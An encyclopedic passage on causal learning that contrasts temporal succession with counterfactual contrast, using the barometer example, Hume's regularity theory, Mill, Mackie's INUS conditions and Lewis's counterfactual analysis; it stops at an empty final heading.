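# Learning that one event causes another from temporal order and from counterfactual contrast

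## Succession and contrast as two kinds of evidence for a cause

Causal learning is the process by which a person, an animal or a machine comes to treat one event as the cause of another. It draws on two main kinds of evidence. One is temporal succession, in which one kind of event regularly follows another, as thunder follows lightning. The other is a contrast between what happens when the candidate cause is present and what happens, or would have happened, when it is absent. The Scottish philosopher David Hume treated the two as equivalent in a 1748 definition of cause, and later philosophers built separate theories on each.

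Succession and contrast usually point to the same cause. A barometer, which measures air pressure, is the standard example of an exception. Its needle repeatedly falls some hours before a storm arrives, so succession alone suggests that the falling needle causes the storm. But forcing the needle down on a fine day would leave the day fine, which shows that the needle doesn't cause the storm. A drop in air pressure moves the needle almost at once and brings the storm later. Air pressure is here a common cause, a factor that produces two events and so makes them occur together although neither produces the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) credits the example to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in 1969.

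### The barometer in numbers

Suppose that air pressure drops on 20% of days. The barometer falls on 95% of those days and, being imperfect, on 5% of the others. Storms follow on 80% of low-pressure days and on 10% of the rest, whatever the barometer does. Over 1,000 days this gives:

| Air pressure | Barometer | Days | Days with a storm | Share with a storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Falls | 190 | 152 | 80% |
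| Low | Does not fall | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Not low | Falls | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Not low | Does not fall | 760 | 76 | 10% |

The barometer falls on 230 days, and storms follow on 156 of them. So P(storm | fall), the probability of a storm given a fall, is 156/230, or about 0.68. The other 770 days bring 84 storms, which makes P(storm | no fall) about 0.11. The difference between these two probabilities is the contingency, for which psychologists write ΔP:

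ΔP = P(storm | fall) − P(storm | no fall) ≈ 0.68 − 0.11 = 0.57

That relationship is strong and useful for forecasting. Now suppose someone tosses a coin each morning and sets the needle low on heads and high on tails. The coin lands heads as often on low-pressure days as on others, so 20% of the "needle low" days have low pressure, the same proportion as among all days. The chance of a storm on those days is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. It is also 0.24 on the "needle high" days, so setting the needle doesn't change the chance of a storm.

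The coin-tosser has carried out an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The philosopher Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, points out that an experimenter could also change a barometer's reading by changing the air pressure itself. Storms would then follow the lowered readings, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the barometer caused them. Setting the reading with a randomising device that has no other connection to the weather avoids this error.

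An observer can reach the right answer from the table without touching the needle. Storms occur on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days, whether or not the barometer falls. Once air pressure is known, the barometer doesn't help predict storms. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this "screening off". This method works only for someone who has thought to record air pressure.

Papineau (1978), in *Salmon, Statistics, and Backwards Causation*, makes the same point with an invented finding about smoking. If smokers and non-smokers with a family history of lung cancer got the disease equally often, and the same held among people without such a history, we would stop blaming cigarettes and suspect an inherited disposition that leads people both to smoke and to fall ill. Papineau also warns that an unknown factor can hide a real cause by exactly cancelling its effect, which leaves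 no association. So neither a ΔP of 0.57 nor a ΔP of zero is enough to establish whether one event causes another.

### Three comparisons that share a name

Writers on causation use "contrast" for three different comparisons.

The contingency, ΔP, is the difference between how often the effect has been observed with the candidate cause and without it. It is better evidence of a cause than succession alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry repeats an old example of salt that a sorcerer has hexed, which dissolves every time someone puts it in water. Unhexed salt dissolves just as reliably, so ΔP is zero. This comparison shows that the hex makes no difference, which a list of successes could not show. But it does not rule out a falling barometer as a cause of storms, because low pressure is more common on days when the needle falls.

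An experiment compares outcomes under intervention. Here the barometer scores zero.

A counterfactual contrast concerns one occasion. On a particular Tuesday the barometer fell and a storm broke. Would the storm have broken if the needle had stayed up? Papineau answers that rain would have followed the drop in pressure anyway. That is surely right, though it depends on how one imagines the alternative. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, a founding paper of the counterfactual approach, argues that if the reading had been higher, we would say that the barometer was malfunctioning, not that the pressure was higher. This blocks the inference that a steady needle would have meant steady pressure, and hence no storm.

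Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) arranges causal questions on three levels that match these comparisons: seeing, doing and imagining. "What does a symptom tell me about a disease?" is a question about seeing, "If I take aspirin, will my headache go?" is about doing, and "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is about imagining. Pearl claims that information from one level cannot, in general, answer questions from a level above it. The barometer illustrates the gap between the first two levels, because a world in which barometers caused storms could produce exactly the same 230 falls followed by 156 storms.

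The comparisons also support different kinds of conclusion. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim about kinds of event. "Jill's heavy smoking caused her to develop lung cancer" is a singular claim about one case, and it implies that Jill did smoke and did fall ill. The general claim implies nothing about Jill, and it can be true even if the singular claim is false, for instance if Jill smoked but asbestos caused her tumour. Contingencies and experiments provide direct evidence about general claims. A singular claim requires a counterfactual contrast with what would have happened in the same case without the cause, which no one can observe.

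### Why nobody observes the alternative

The statistician Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the difficulty its usual name, the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Take a unit u, which might be a person, a room or a day. Let Y₁(u) be the outcome if u is exposed to the cause and Y₀(u) the outcome if it is not. The effect of the cause on that unit is

Y₁(u) − Y₀(u)

and nobody can observe both terms. A fourth-grader who spends the year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend that year on the standard one. One of the two test scores will exist, and the other never will. The formula also brings out something that Holland found missing in Hume: an effect is always relative to an alternative. "What did the programme do?" has no answer until someone says what the pupil would otherwise have studied.

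When you flick a light switch on and then off, you see the light on at one moment and off a second later. You can treat these as the two possible outcomes for a single moment only if you assume that the room behaves the same from one second to the next and that the first flick did not alter the second. You would be less sure of this if the light had been flickering by itself all evening. Holland calls relying on such assumptions the scientific solution. Its other form is to take two units that seem alike in every relevant way, such as two carefully prepared laboratory samples, treat only one, and use the other to judge what would have happened without the treatment. This likeness is also an assumption, though it may be very well supported.

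The statistical solution gives up on the single unit and estimates the average effect over many. Some units get the treatment, others do not, and the investigator compares the group averages. For this to work the groups must be comparable to begin with. When the effect is the same for every unit, Holland shows that

observed difference = causal effect + (average Y₀ among the exposed − average Y₀ among the unexposed)

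The term in brackets is the difference the two groups would have shown without exposure. For the barometer, the causal effect is zero, so this term equals the entire contingency, 0.68 − 0.11 = 0.57. Days on which the needle falls would have been stormier anyway. Random assignment makes the exposed and unexposed groups alike on average, which brings the term to zero.

Even a perfect experiment may not show whether a drug caused a particular patient's recovery, because it measures average effects. Suppose that in a large randomised trial 60% of patients recover with a drug and 40% recover without it. In one population that fits these figures, the drug cures 20% of patients, 40% recover regardless, and 40% stay ill regardless. In a second, the drug cures 60% and prevents the remaining 40% from recovering. If Alice took the drug and recovered, the chance that it caused her recovery is one in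 three in the first population and 100% in the second, and the trial results cannot show which population she belongs to.

Wu and Wang (2026) state in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* that randomisation reveals how outcomes are distributed with and without treatment, but not how the two outcomes pair up within the same people. Investigators can determine the pairing only by making a further assumption. If they assume that the drug harms nobody, the answer for Alice is one in three. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) lists the pairing of one patient's two outcomes as an assumption to impose, since no trial can measure it.

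Experiments can still measure some counterfactual quantities. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) worked out which ones a physical procedure could sample, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) restates their test. A quantity fails the test if it requires two versions of the same variable in the same unit. The clearest example is Alice's outcome with and without the drug.

*What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) concludes that judging counterfactual statements "rests on conviction, on choices". That seems too strong for everyday cases. If everybody who took a drug recovered and nobody else did, only one population would fit the trial, and the averages would show what would have happened to each patient under the other treatment. Light switches are close to that extreme, which is why people feel they know what a switch did, although they still have to infer what would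 have happened otherwise.

The inference can rest on comparison cases or on a causal model, which represents what depends on what and lets one work out the result of an intervention. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how people seem to use such models. To decide whether seafood caused a rash, you imagine the evening without the seafood and see whether the rash still appears. Imagining a change in this way is different from drawing a conclusion from an observation. Suppose a small fire starts in a barn and the sprinklers put it out. If you had noticed that the sprinklers were off, you might have inferred that there was no fire. But to work out what would have happened had the sprinklers failed, you have to keep the fire and change only the sprinklers, and the barn burns down. A wrong model will give a wrong alternative, and you can't correct the error by observing that alternative,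 because it never happened.

### What the order of events settles

Temporal order seems to add direction, which contingency lacks. In the barometer figures, the barometer had fallen on 156 of the 240 days with storms, or 65%, and on 74 of the 760 days without storms, or about 10%. Storms therefore raise the probability of barometer falls by 0.55, nearly as much as falls raise the probability of storms. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry notes that whenever one event makes another more probable, the second also makes the first more probable.

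Temporal order can rule out one direction of causation. The barometer's needle fell before the storm, so the storm did not make it fall. This inference relies on the principle of temporal priority, that a cause comes before its effect. Nobody disputes the principle for barometers and storms, but whether it holds by definition is disputed. In Holland's model, an effect that precedes its cause is meaningless. Lewis does not make the principle part of the concept of a cause, because some legitimate hypotheses in physics involve backward or simultaneous causation.

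Experiments also depend on temporal order. In Holland's model, an outcome must take its value after exposure to the cause, so anyone who makes a randomised comparison has already judged which came first.

Temporal order cannot separate a cause from an early side effect of something else. Lewis makes this objection to repairing the analysis with a rule about time, since the barometer reading does come before the storm and so satisfies the rule. To conclude that X caused Y merely because Y came after X is the post hoc fallacy, from the Latin *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, "after this, therefore because of this". A person commits it by blaming a vaccine for an illness only because the illness began the day after the vaccination. Among millions of vaccinated people, some would have fallen ill that day anyway, so the useful figure is how many people fall ill on an ordinary day without a vaccination.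 Repetition is good evidence against coincidence, since a chance pairing will seldom recur for years, but it does not rule out a common cause. Watching the barometer for ten thousand more days would give a more precise estimate of 0.57, but the effect of forcing the needle would still be zero.

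## Hume's account of causes as regular succession

Hume wanted to know what people have in mind when they call one thing the cause of another. He believed that every simple idea copies an impression, his word for something sensed or felt, so he set out to find the impression behind the idea of a cause. He describes this search in the first book of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again, more briefly, in the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748).

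### Contiguity and priority

In *Of probability; and of the idea of cause and effect*, Hume starts with a single instance in which one moving body strikes another and the second moves off. He finds that the bodies are contiguous (next to each other in space and time) and that the first motion comes before the second. When a cause seems to act at a distance, people usually find a chain of contiguous causes in between, and when they can't find one, they presume it exists. Hume held to contiguity only provisionally, and the philosopher Peter Millican points out in *Notes on Hume on Causation* that the *Enquiry*'s definitions leave it out.

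Hume argued that a cause must come before its effect, against some philosophers who thought the two could be simultaneous. He started from the maxim that if something exists for a while in its complete state without producing an effect, it can't be the sole cause of that effect, because something else must have set it off. If one cause can act instantly, Hume says, then all of them must, since a cause that acts even a moment later didn't act when it could have, and so by the maxim it isn't the sole cause. But if every effect is simultaneous with its cause, a whole chain of causes and effects happens in an instant. Nothing would then come after anything else, and the result would be "the utter annihilation of time".

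The step from one cause being simultaneous with its effect to all causes being so is weak. A hand moves at the same moment as the pen it grips, but that doesn't show that a fuse should set off its charge without burning down first. The maxim also counts against Hume's own view. If a cause must exist before its effect, it exists for some time, however short, without the effect, and so is never the sole cause. Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), gave the counterexample of a ball that lies on a cushion and causes the hollow beneath it, though the two exist together. Hume could answer that the ball touched the cushion before the cushion gave way, but that explains how the hollow formed better than why it stays. He admitted that priority was controversial, and told readers who disliked the argument to suppose the conclusion anyway, since the point mattered little.

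Contiguity and priority aren't enough to make one event the cause of another. A clock may tick beside a kettle just before the kettle boils, but nobody thinks the tick made it boil. Saying that a cause "produces" its effect doesn't help, because "produce" is only another word for "cause". Hume says there must also be a necessary connection between the two events, but he can't find one when he looks at two colliding bodies.

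### Constant conjunction and the problem of induction

Hume therefore asks instead how people infer an effect from a cause. In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea* he takes the case of flame and heat. We remember many flames, each accompanied by heat in the same order. "Without any farther ceremony", we call the flame the cause and the heat the effect. This adds a third relation, constant conjunction, meaning that things like the first have always been followed by things like the second.

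But the inference to the next flame goes beyond anything that anyone remembers. If reason supported it, Hume says, it would need the premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and that "the course of nature continues always uniformly the same". He considers the two kinds of argument that might establish this premise:

1. A demonstration, as in mathematics, would show that the opposite is impossible. But we can imagine without contradiction that nature changes course, so no demonstration exists.
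2. An argument from experience would say that nature has been uniform so far and so probably will be again. But every argument from past to future already assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. This one assumes what it is meant to prove.

This is the problem of induction. Hume argues that we can't solve it by supposing that past flames had a power to heat which guarantees the next effect. Only experience could tell us that the same power will accompany the same visible qualities next time, and relying on experience raises the same problem again. He concludes that custom, not reasoning, leads people to infer heat from flame, but he doesn't conclude that they should stop making the inference.

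The problem also covers claims about what would have happened, such as "If nobody had lit the fire, the room would have stayed cold." Nobody observed that case. The evidence for the claim comes from other rooms, or from this room on other evenings, and it bears on this evening only if the unobserved case resembles those. Hume says we believe that a thing stayed the same while we were away because we think we would have seen no change if we had kept watching it, and that this belief can rest only on cause and effect. Holland's assumption that a room behaves the same from one second to the next is the uniformity premise applied to a light switch.

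An agent can't escape the problem of induction by switching from succession to counterfactual contrast. Supporting a counterfactual also takes more than a true generalisation. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out in the 1940s that even if all the coins in his pocket on a certain day were silver, nobody would infer that a penny would have been silver had he put it there. Only regularities that are laws, rather than accidents, support claims about cases that never occurred.

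### Where the idea of necessity comes from

After explaining the inference, Hume returns to the missing connection in *Of the idea of necessary connexion*. People get the idea that a billiard ball had to move when another struck it only after seeing many similar collisions, so repetition must add something. Hume concludes that it changes only the observer, who comes to expect the second ball to move on seeing the first one strike. Repetition reveals nothing new in the balls, because the hundredth collision looks like the first, and it produces nothing new in them, because today's collision is unaffected by one that happened a year ago.

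Hume says that we feel this "determination of the mind", and that the feeling is the impression he was looking for. He concludes that necessity "exists in the mind, not in objects". People think they find it in the balls because the mind tends "to spread itself on external objects".

Hume expected readers to find it absurd that causal necessity comes from us, since causes were surely at work before there were minds to observe them. He answers that contiguity, succession and resemblance hold among objects whether or not anyone is thinking about them, and only the necessity depends on us. A second difficulty is that "determination" sounds like a causal word, so Hume seems to explain causation by a cause. He accepts this and applies his account to the mind as well. Seeing a flame and thinking of heat are also constantly conjoined, and we perceive no tie between them either. Millican suggests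 that the hint of circularity may be why Hume writes of a "customary transition" in the *Enquiry* instead.

### Two definitions and a counterfactual

The *Treatise* then gives two definitions of a cause. The first defines it as an object that precedes and touches another, where all objects like the cause stand in the same relations to objects like the effect. The second defines it as an object that precedes and touches another, and is so joined with it that the thought of one leads the mind to the thought of the other. The definitions don't always agree, since two kinds of event may go together everywhere without anyone noticing, which satisfies only the first. A prejudiced person may also expect dishonesty from every foreigner, a habit of mind that fits the second definition even though no such regularity exists.

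In the *Enquiry* Hume restates the regularity definition and then adds, as though it meant the same thing, that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". This addition doesn't follow from the definition. Suppose a nurse rings a bell at 6:59 each morning and the patient always wakes, while an alarm clock is set for 7:00. The ringing and the waking fit the regularity definition, but if the nurse hadn't rung the bell this morning, the alarm would have woken the patient a minute later.

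Hume's *Treatise* narrows the gap between regular succession and counterfactual dependence by adding the principle that the same effect never arises except from the same cause. On this principle, if a bell causes waking, nobody ever wakes without a bell. But even when two events never occur without each other, that regularity does not settle whether the second would have happened without the first. A barometer might fall before every storm and at no other time, yet holding its needle up would not prevent a storm.

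Scholars disagree about what Hume's two definitions of cause are for. Millican (2024), in *Hume as Regularity Theorist*, argues that the first states what causes are, and that the second only identifies the impression from which we get the idea of necessity. His main evidence is how Hume later uses them. When Hume argues that matter might cause thought, he says that constantly conjoined objects count as causes and effects "upon that account only", and it doesn't matter whether his opponents feel inclined to make the inference. Hume also gives two definitions of necessity, one by constant conjunction and one by inference. Millican reasons that if the first definition of cause makes causation objective, the matching definition of necessity makes necessity objective too. The drawback of this reading is that Millican has to treat the *Treatise*'s remarks about necessity existing only in the mind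 as overstatement that Hume later dropped.

Beebee (2011), in *Hume's Two Definitions*, takes Hume's definitions of cause to describe two mental procedures by which people arrive at causal judgements. One is automatic, as when someone who has seen many collisions sees another and at once thinks of the strike as the cause. The other is deliberate comparison. As a graduate student, Beebee sometimes found her hands shaking uncontrollably. She ruled out cold and nerves because her hands had also shaken when she was neither cold nor nervous. Heavy coffee drinking had preceded every episode she could recall, so she blamed the coffee, although she had never formed a habit of expecting shakes after it. The example fits the first definition less neatly than it seems to, because that definition requires shaking to follow coffee, and she checked that coffee had come before shaking. She then cut down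 on coffee and the shaking stopped, which is better evidence that coffee was the cause than either of those regularities.

Beebee's reading explains why Hume wanted two definitions, and Hume's own wording supports it, since he says that one treats causation as a comparison of ideas and the other as an association between them. Her reading takes no side on what causation itself is. On that question, the passages Millican collects are strong evidence that Hume judged causes by regularity, although other readers have credited Hume with a belief in hidden powers, or with the view that causal talk projects our habits of expectation onto the world. Millican and Beebee differ on a point that matters for any learner. Beebee takes "constant conjunction" to mean conjunction in the cases observed so far, while a regularity that makes a causal belief true has to hold in all cases, and inferring the second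 from the first raises the problem of induction.

### Rules that compare cases

In *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects*, Hume lists eight rules for deciding which successions are causal. The first three require that a cause be contiguous with its effect, precede it and be constantly united with it. The fourth is that the same cause always has the same effect, and the effect no other cause. The next three compare cases. If different objects have the same effect, it must come from something they share. If two similar objects have different effects, the difference "must proceed from that particular, in which they differ". If an effect grows and shrinks with its cause, each part of the effect should be attributed to a part of the cause. Hume warns against applying this seventh rule too widely, since increasing warmth gives more pleasure only until it becomes painful.

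The sixth rule, about similar objects with different effects, closely resembles the method of difference that John Stuart Mill set out a century later in *A System of Logic* (1843). Mill compares two instances that are alike in every circumstance but one. If the phenomenon occurs only in the instance where that circumstance is present, the circumstance is the cause, the effect, or an indispensable part of the cause. In his example, we know that a shot through the heart killed a man because he was alive and well a moment earlier and nothing had changed except the wound. A single death is enough to identify the cause, provided that the two moments are alike in every other respect.

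Mill's method of difference requires two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one, which ordinary observation seldom provides. Two days with different barometer readings, for example, nearly always differ in air pressure as well. Mill therefore regarded the method as one for experiments, where the investigator introduces the single change. Hume also thought his own rules were hard to apply, calling them "very easy in their invention, but extremely difficult in their application". He wrote that an experimenter must keep running new trials to find out whether each circumstance of the first trial was essential.

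Hume's theory of regular succession thus came with a method that relies on contrast. He derives the sixth rule from the fourth, that like causes have like effects, which people learn from experience. Without the fourth rule, a difference between two cases would not reveal a cause, because the same object might behave differently on two occasions. Mill's method depends on a similar principle, that every event has a cause which it regularly follows, and Mill too thought that we learn it by observing nature. Both men therefore make the contrast depend on prior knowledge of regularities, though the contrast also helps to show which regularities to believe.

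Millican (2019), in *What Hume Really Thought about Causation*, notes that nearly all of Hume's rules treat a cause as simply present or absent, while the physics of colliding balls relates continuous quantities such as mass and velocity. The *Enquiry* does better because it refers to forces and laws of motion.

### Day and night, fire and light, and single trials

Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid objected in his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788) that Hume's definition makes night the cause of day and day the cause of night, since no two things have followed each other more constantly. Millican counts Reid among several early critics who thought counterexamples refuted Hume's definition.

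Hume's eighth rule partly explains how night can regularly precede day without causing it. Under this rule, which repeats a maxim from his argument about simultaneous causes, something that exists for a time in its full state without an effect isn't the sole cause of that effect. Night lasts for hours before day comes, so it can't be the sole cause of day, but it could still be part of the cause. Mill went further and required the succession to be unconditional. Day follows night only if the sun rises, and if the sun went out, night could last for ever.

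Mill's answer is right about night and day, but "if the sun went out" is a counterfactual, and a regularity theorist shouldn't need one. The theorist can use actual cases instead. Near the poles a night may last for months. A lamp lights a dark room at midnight, and a thick curtain darkens one at noon. In all these cases light follows the arrival of rays from a source, whatever came before, and this wider regularity covers the daily one and explains where it fails. The reply depends on having such cases. People who had lived only at the equator, without lamps or curtains, would have seen only the alternation that Reid described.

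Joint effects of a common cause are harder for Hume's account to handle. The *Enquiry*'s fourth section calls heat and light "collateral effects" of fire and allows an inference from one to the other, so Hume knew of such cases. Yet if the light of a fire always reached people shortly before its warmth, the light would cause the warmth by his first definition. Here too, Hume would advise looking at more cases. Fireflies glow without warming anybody, and a hot iron can burn a hand in the dark. The comparison separates light from heat because each sometimes occurs without the other.

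Causes learned from a single trial seem to refute Hume. A child can learn that a hot stove burns by touching it once, without observing a constant conjunction. In the *Enquiry* Hume calls it "unpardonable temerity" to judge the whole course of nature from one experiment, but in the *Treatise* he allows an argument from "one single experiment, when duly prepar'd and examin'd". The two passages are consistent if the second is about people who have already seen many times that like causes have like effects. One clean trial lets them apply that principle to a new substance, so their inference still depends on repetition, but at a more general level.

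That is a fair account of a chemist, but it is less convincing for a small child, who may not have the general principle yet. It also doesn't explain which feature of the stove the child should blame. The philosopher C. J. Ducasse drew the opposite conclusion in 1926. He defined the cause of a change as the only other change in its immediate surroundings just before it, which makes the single case basic and generalisation secondary. But observing that only one thing changed is as hard as meeting Mill's condition, and in practice people use what they know of other cases to decide what to ignore.

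### Mackie's INUS conditions and later versions

Hume's definition requires that all objects like the cause have the effect following them. Most everyday causes fail this test. A short circuit may burn down a house, though most short circuits don't start fires and many fires start in other ways. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie, in *Causes and Conditions* (1965), rebuilt the regularity theory to allow for this. Suppose that for a certain type of house the full regularity is:

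fire = (short circuit AND flammable material nearby AND no sprinkler) OR (overturned lamp AND dry curtains AND no sprinkler) OR …

The short circuit is insufficient for a fire, because nothing burns in a bare concrete room. It is a non-redundant part of the first bracket, since flammable material without a sprinkler doesn't catch fire by itself. The first bracket as a whole is unnecessary, because a lamp could also start a fire, but it is sufficient. The short circuit is therefore called an INUS condition, after the initials of these four adjectives. To say that the short circuit caused this particular fire, Mackie also requires that the rest of its bracket was present and that no rival bracket was complete. The lamp on the table is intact, so the bracket containing it was not complete.

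The analysis makes Hume's talk of similar objects more precise, and it builds in a contrast, because a factor is non-redundant only if the others fall short without it. It still has trouble with common causes. In *The Cement of the Universe* (1974) Mackie discusses factory hooters in Manchester that sound at five o'clock, just before workers in London stop for the day. A simplified version goes like this:

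hooter sounds = (five o'clock AND power on) OR test by a mechanic

Londoners stop = (five o'clock AND working day) OR fire drill

In Mackie's example, a factory hooter in Manchester sounds at five o'clock, when workers in London also stop work. If the hooter sounds and no mechanic is testing it, it must be five o'clock. So "hooter AND no test AND working day" is sufficient for the Londoners to stop, and all three parts are needed. The hooter is therefore an INUS condition (an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition) of their stopping, although it doesn't cause it. We could add that a factor is a cause only if no sufficient set of conditions that omits it is present. This excludes the hooter, because "five o'clock AND working day" is sufficient on an ordinary afternoon, but it also excludes five o'clock, because the set containing the hooter is sufficient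 too. Mackie concluded that regularities alone don't amount to causation.

Michael Baumgartner, a philosopher who has defended regularity theories since 2008, replies that the list of brackets must itself contain nothing redundant. If the list for London includes both brackets, it still covers every stoppage after the hooter's bracket is removed. Without "five o'clock AND working day", it misses the afternoons when the power failed in Manchester and the Londoners went home anyway. The hooter's bracket is therefore the redundant one. The method works because the hooter sometimes failed. If it had sounded at five every day, and nobody had ever tested it at that hour, either bracket could replace the other and nobody could tell from the regularities which was right. The imperfect barometer helps in the same way, since low pressure still brings storms on days when the needle doesn't fall.

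Other current versions return to Hume's second definition and centre on inference, but from laws rather than from habit. Holger Andreas and Mario Günther have developed one since about 2020. Roughly, one suspends judgement about whether the candidate cause and the effect occurred, keeps the relevant laws and background facts, and then supposes that the candidate occurred. It counts as a cause if the effect follows by steps that each run forward in time. The hooter doesn't count, because one has to reason from it back to its being five o'clock before reasoning forward to London. This works only if the list of laws leaves out the direct regularity between hooters and Londoners, which is also true. Like Hume's definition, the theory uses the direction of time to tell causes from effects, so it can't explain why causes come first.

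## Counterfactual and interventionist accounts

If the factory hooter in Manchester had stayed silent one afternoon, the workers in London would still have gone home at five. By this counterfactual test, the hooter doesn't cause them to leave, which is the right answer in a case that regularity theorists find hard. Yet for more than two centuries after Hume gave a one-line counterfactual definition of causation, hardly anyone built a theory on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) attributes the delay to the obscurity of counterfactuals. They concern things that never happened, and empiricists couldn't see what would make them true. Logicians worked out an answer around 1970, and the American philosopher David Lewis used it in 1973 to define causation.

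### Closest worlds

The answer relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have gone. Lewis believed that these worlds are as real as ours, though most philosophers who use the idea don't. One world is closer to the actual world than another if it resembles the actual world more. Lewis's rule is then:

"If A were the case, C would be the case" is true if some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C.

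(The statement also counts as trivially true if no possible world contains A.) Take "If Ann had not struck the match, the candle would have stayed dark." Among the worlds where Ann leaves the match in its box, the candle stays dark in some and lights by itself in others. Candles don't light by themselves in our world, so the worlds where one does are less like ours, and the statement is true.

Lewis uses such statements to define causal dependence. When events c and e have both occurred, e causally depends on c if e would not have occurred without c. The events must be distinct, so neither can be part of the other. You wouldn't have written "Larry" if you hadn't written "rr", but writing those two letters is part of writing the name, not a cause of it. Lewis counts c as a cause of e if a chain of causal dependences, often with only one link, leads from c to e.

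Regular succession still has a place in this theory. How close a world is to ours depends partly on how far it obeys our laws of nature, and Lewis took laws to be the regularities in the simplest and most informative summary of everything that happens.

### Backtracking

Suppose the air pressure dropped at 8:55, the barometer's needle fell at 9:00 and a storm broke at 3:00. On what Lewis calls the standard reading of a counterfactual, the storm did not depend on the needle. If the needle had not fallen, history would have been the same until just before 9:00. The pressure would still have dropped, the needle would somehow have stuck, and the storm would still have broken at 3:00. An argument that the storm did depend on the needle might combine two claims. The first is that if the needle had not fallen, the pressure would not have dropped, and the second is that if the pressure had not dropped,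 there would have been no storm. Lewis accepts the second claim but rejects the first, because it requires reasoning from a change at 9:00 back to a change in an earlier cause, which he calls backtracking.

People sometimes backtrack, and they are not always wrong to do so. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, borrows the example of Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and then Jack would help. Lewis thinks each conclusion is true under a different reading of the counterfactual, and that the phrase "would have to have been" often marks the unusual reading. His definition of a cause uses only the standard reading.

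Lewis defends this restriction independently of the barometer case, by arguing that people keep the past fixed even when they aren't discussing causes. Someone who says "If I were acting differently now, I would be taking revenge for what he did last year" assumes that last year's wrong would still have happened. This is good evidence about ordinary speech. Lewis does allow the last moments before the supposed event to differ. If we suppose that someone struck a match at noon, and the match was lying a foot from the matchbox, we also have to suppose that it moved that foot first.

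### Gretta's egg

Lewis could have defined counterfactuals so that the past is always held fixed. He chose not to, partly because suppositions such as "if kangaroos had no tails" don't concern a particular time, and partly because that definition would rule out time travel and other backward influences that some physicists take seriously. He wanted the usual dependence of later events on earlier ones to follow from facts about our world.

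Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, sets out Lewis's reasoning with an example. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot frying pan. What would have happened if she hadn't? Lewis assumes that the laws are deterministic, so that the state of the world at one time fixes its state at every other time. Three kinds of world without the cracking then compete to be the closest:

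- No law fails. Since this world differs from ours at 8:00, determinism makes it differ at all times, back into the remote past.
- A few extra neurons fire in Gretta's brain just before 8:00, against the actual laws, and she returns the egg to the fridge. Lewis calls such a violation a miracle. The past matches ours exactly and the future doesn't.
- The miracle comes at 8:05. Everything afterwards matches our world exactly, but the past is one in which Gretta never cracked the egg.

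Lewis needs the early miracle to win. He ranks the standards of closeness in this order:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Make the region of exact match with the actual world as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate resemblance.

The law-abiding world has no region of exact match, so it is less similar to ours than the world with the early miracle. The world with the late miracle matches ours for the whole future, but Lewis thinks it would need an enormous miracle. By 8:05 the cracking has left many traces. Gretta remembers it, egg has stuck to the pan, and a neighbour may have filmed it. If Gretta never cracked the egg, it seems the miracle has to produce each of these traces separately. The world with the early miracle is therefore the most similar to ours, so Gretta's breakfast depends on the cracking,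 while the events of the night before don't.

The four standards do not mention past or future. Lewis gets the direction from what he calls the asymmetry of overdetermination. An event usually leaves many traces, and he thought that, given the laws, each of many separate sets of these traces would be enough to establish that the event took place. But few events have more than one sufficient cause at the same time, as a death does when two bullets pierce a man's heart together.

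Lewis uses the fourth standard to answer an objection from the philosopher Kit Fine. Most people accept that if President Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. Yet a world in which the signal fizzles out seems much more like ours than one destroyed by nuclear war. Lewis replies that this world would not match ours exactly, because it would contain Nixon's fingerprint on the button, a slightly warmer wire and a click on the tape, and an approximate match doesn't justify a second miracle. He admits that he found the ranking by working back from counterfactuals that people already accept, so it organises such judgements but would be little help to someone who had none.

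### Elga's objection

Elga argues that a small miracle at 8:05 is enough. In a film of the actual events run backwards from that time, the cooked egg gives its heat back to the pan and turns liquid. Vibrations in the pan and the air converge on it and throw it up into the shell, which seals around it. The laws permit this, but it requires extremely precise coordination among the molecules, which almost any slight change destroys. If a few molecules in the pan start out of place, they knock their neighbours off course, the disturbance spreads, and the converging waves never form. The egg in the backward film then just sits in the pan and cools.

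Played forwards, the altered film shows a world in which an egg that nobody cracked has long been lying in the pan. It warms up by itself until 8:05, when one tiny miracle occurs, and from then on everything matches our world. Lewis had assumed that without a cracking there could be no traces of one just before 8:05. Elga's world contains such traces, but they are false. Gretta's memory of cracking the egg arose through a very unlikely but lawful sequence of events, without a miracle. This world and the one that matches our past each contain only one small miracle, so Lewis's standards give no reason to prefer the second. Elga finds the same problem with milk mixing into coffee, glasses shattering and balloons popping.

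The objection defeats Lewis's explanation as it stands, but not the practice he wanted to explain, because people who keep the past fixed still reach the right conclusions about eggs and barometers. Price and Weslake, in *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*, think that the explanation can work only if we also assume that the universe began in a state of extremely low entropy (roughly, with its energy highly concentrated). This assumption excludes pasts like the one with the self-warming egg. But even with it, the explanation has trouble with cases such as one from the philosopher Mathias Frisch, in which a gas starts in either the left or the right half of a container and then spreads through both. Afterwards the two histories may differ only in the positions of a few molecules, so a tiny change now could go with a large change in the past.

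### Hume's convention

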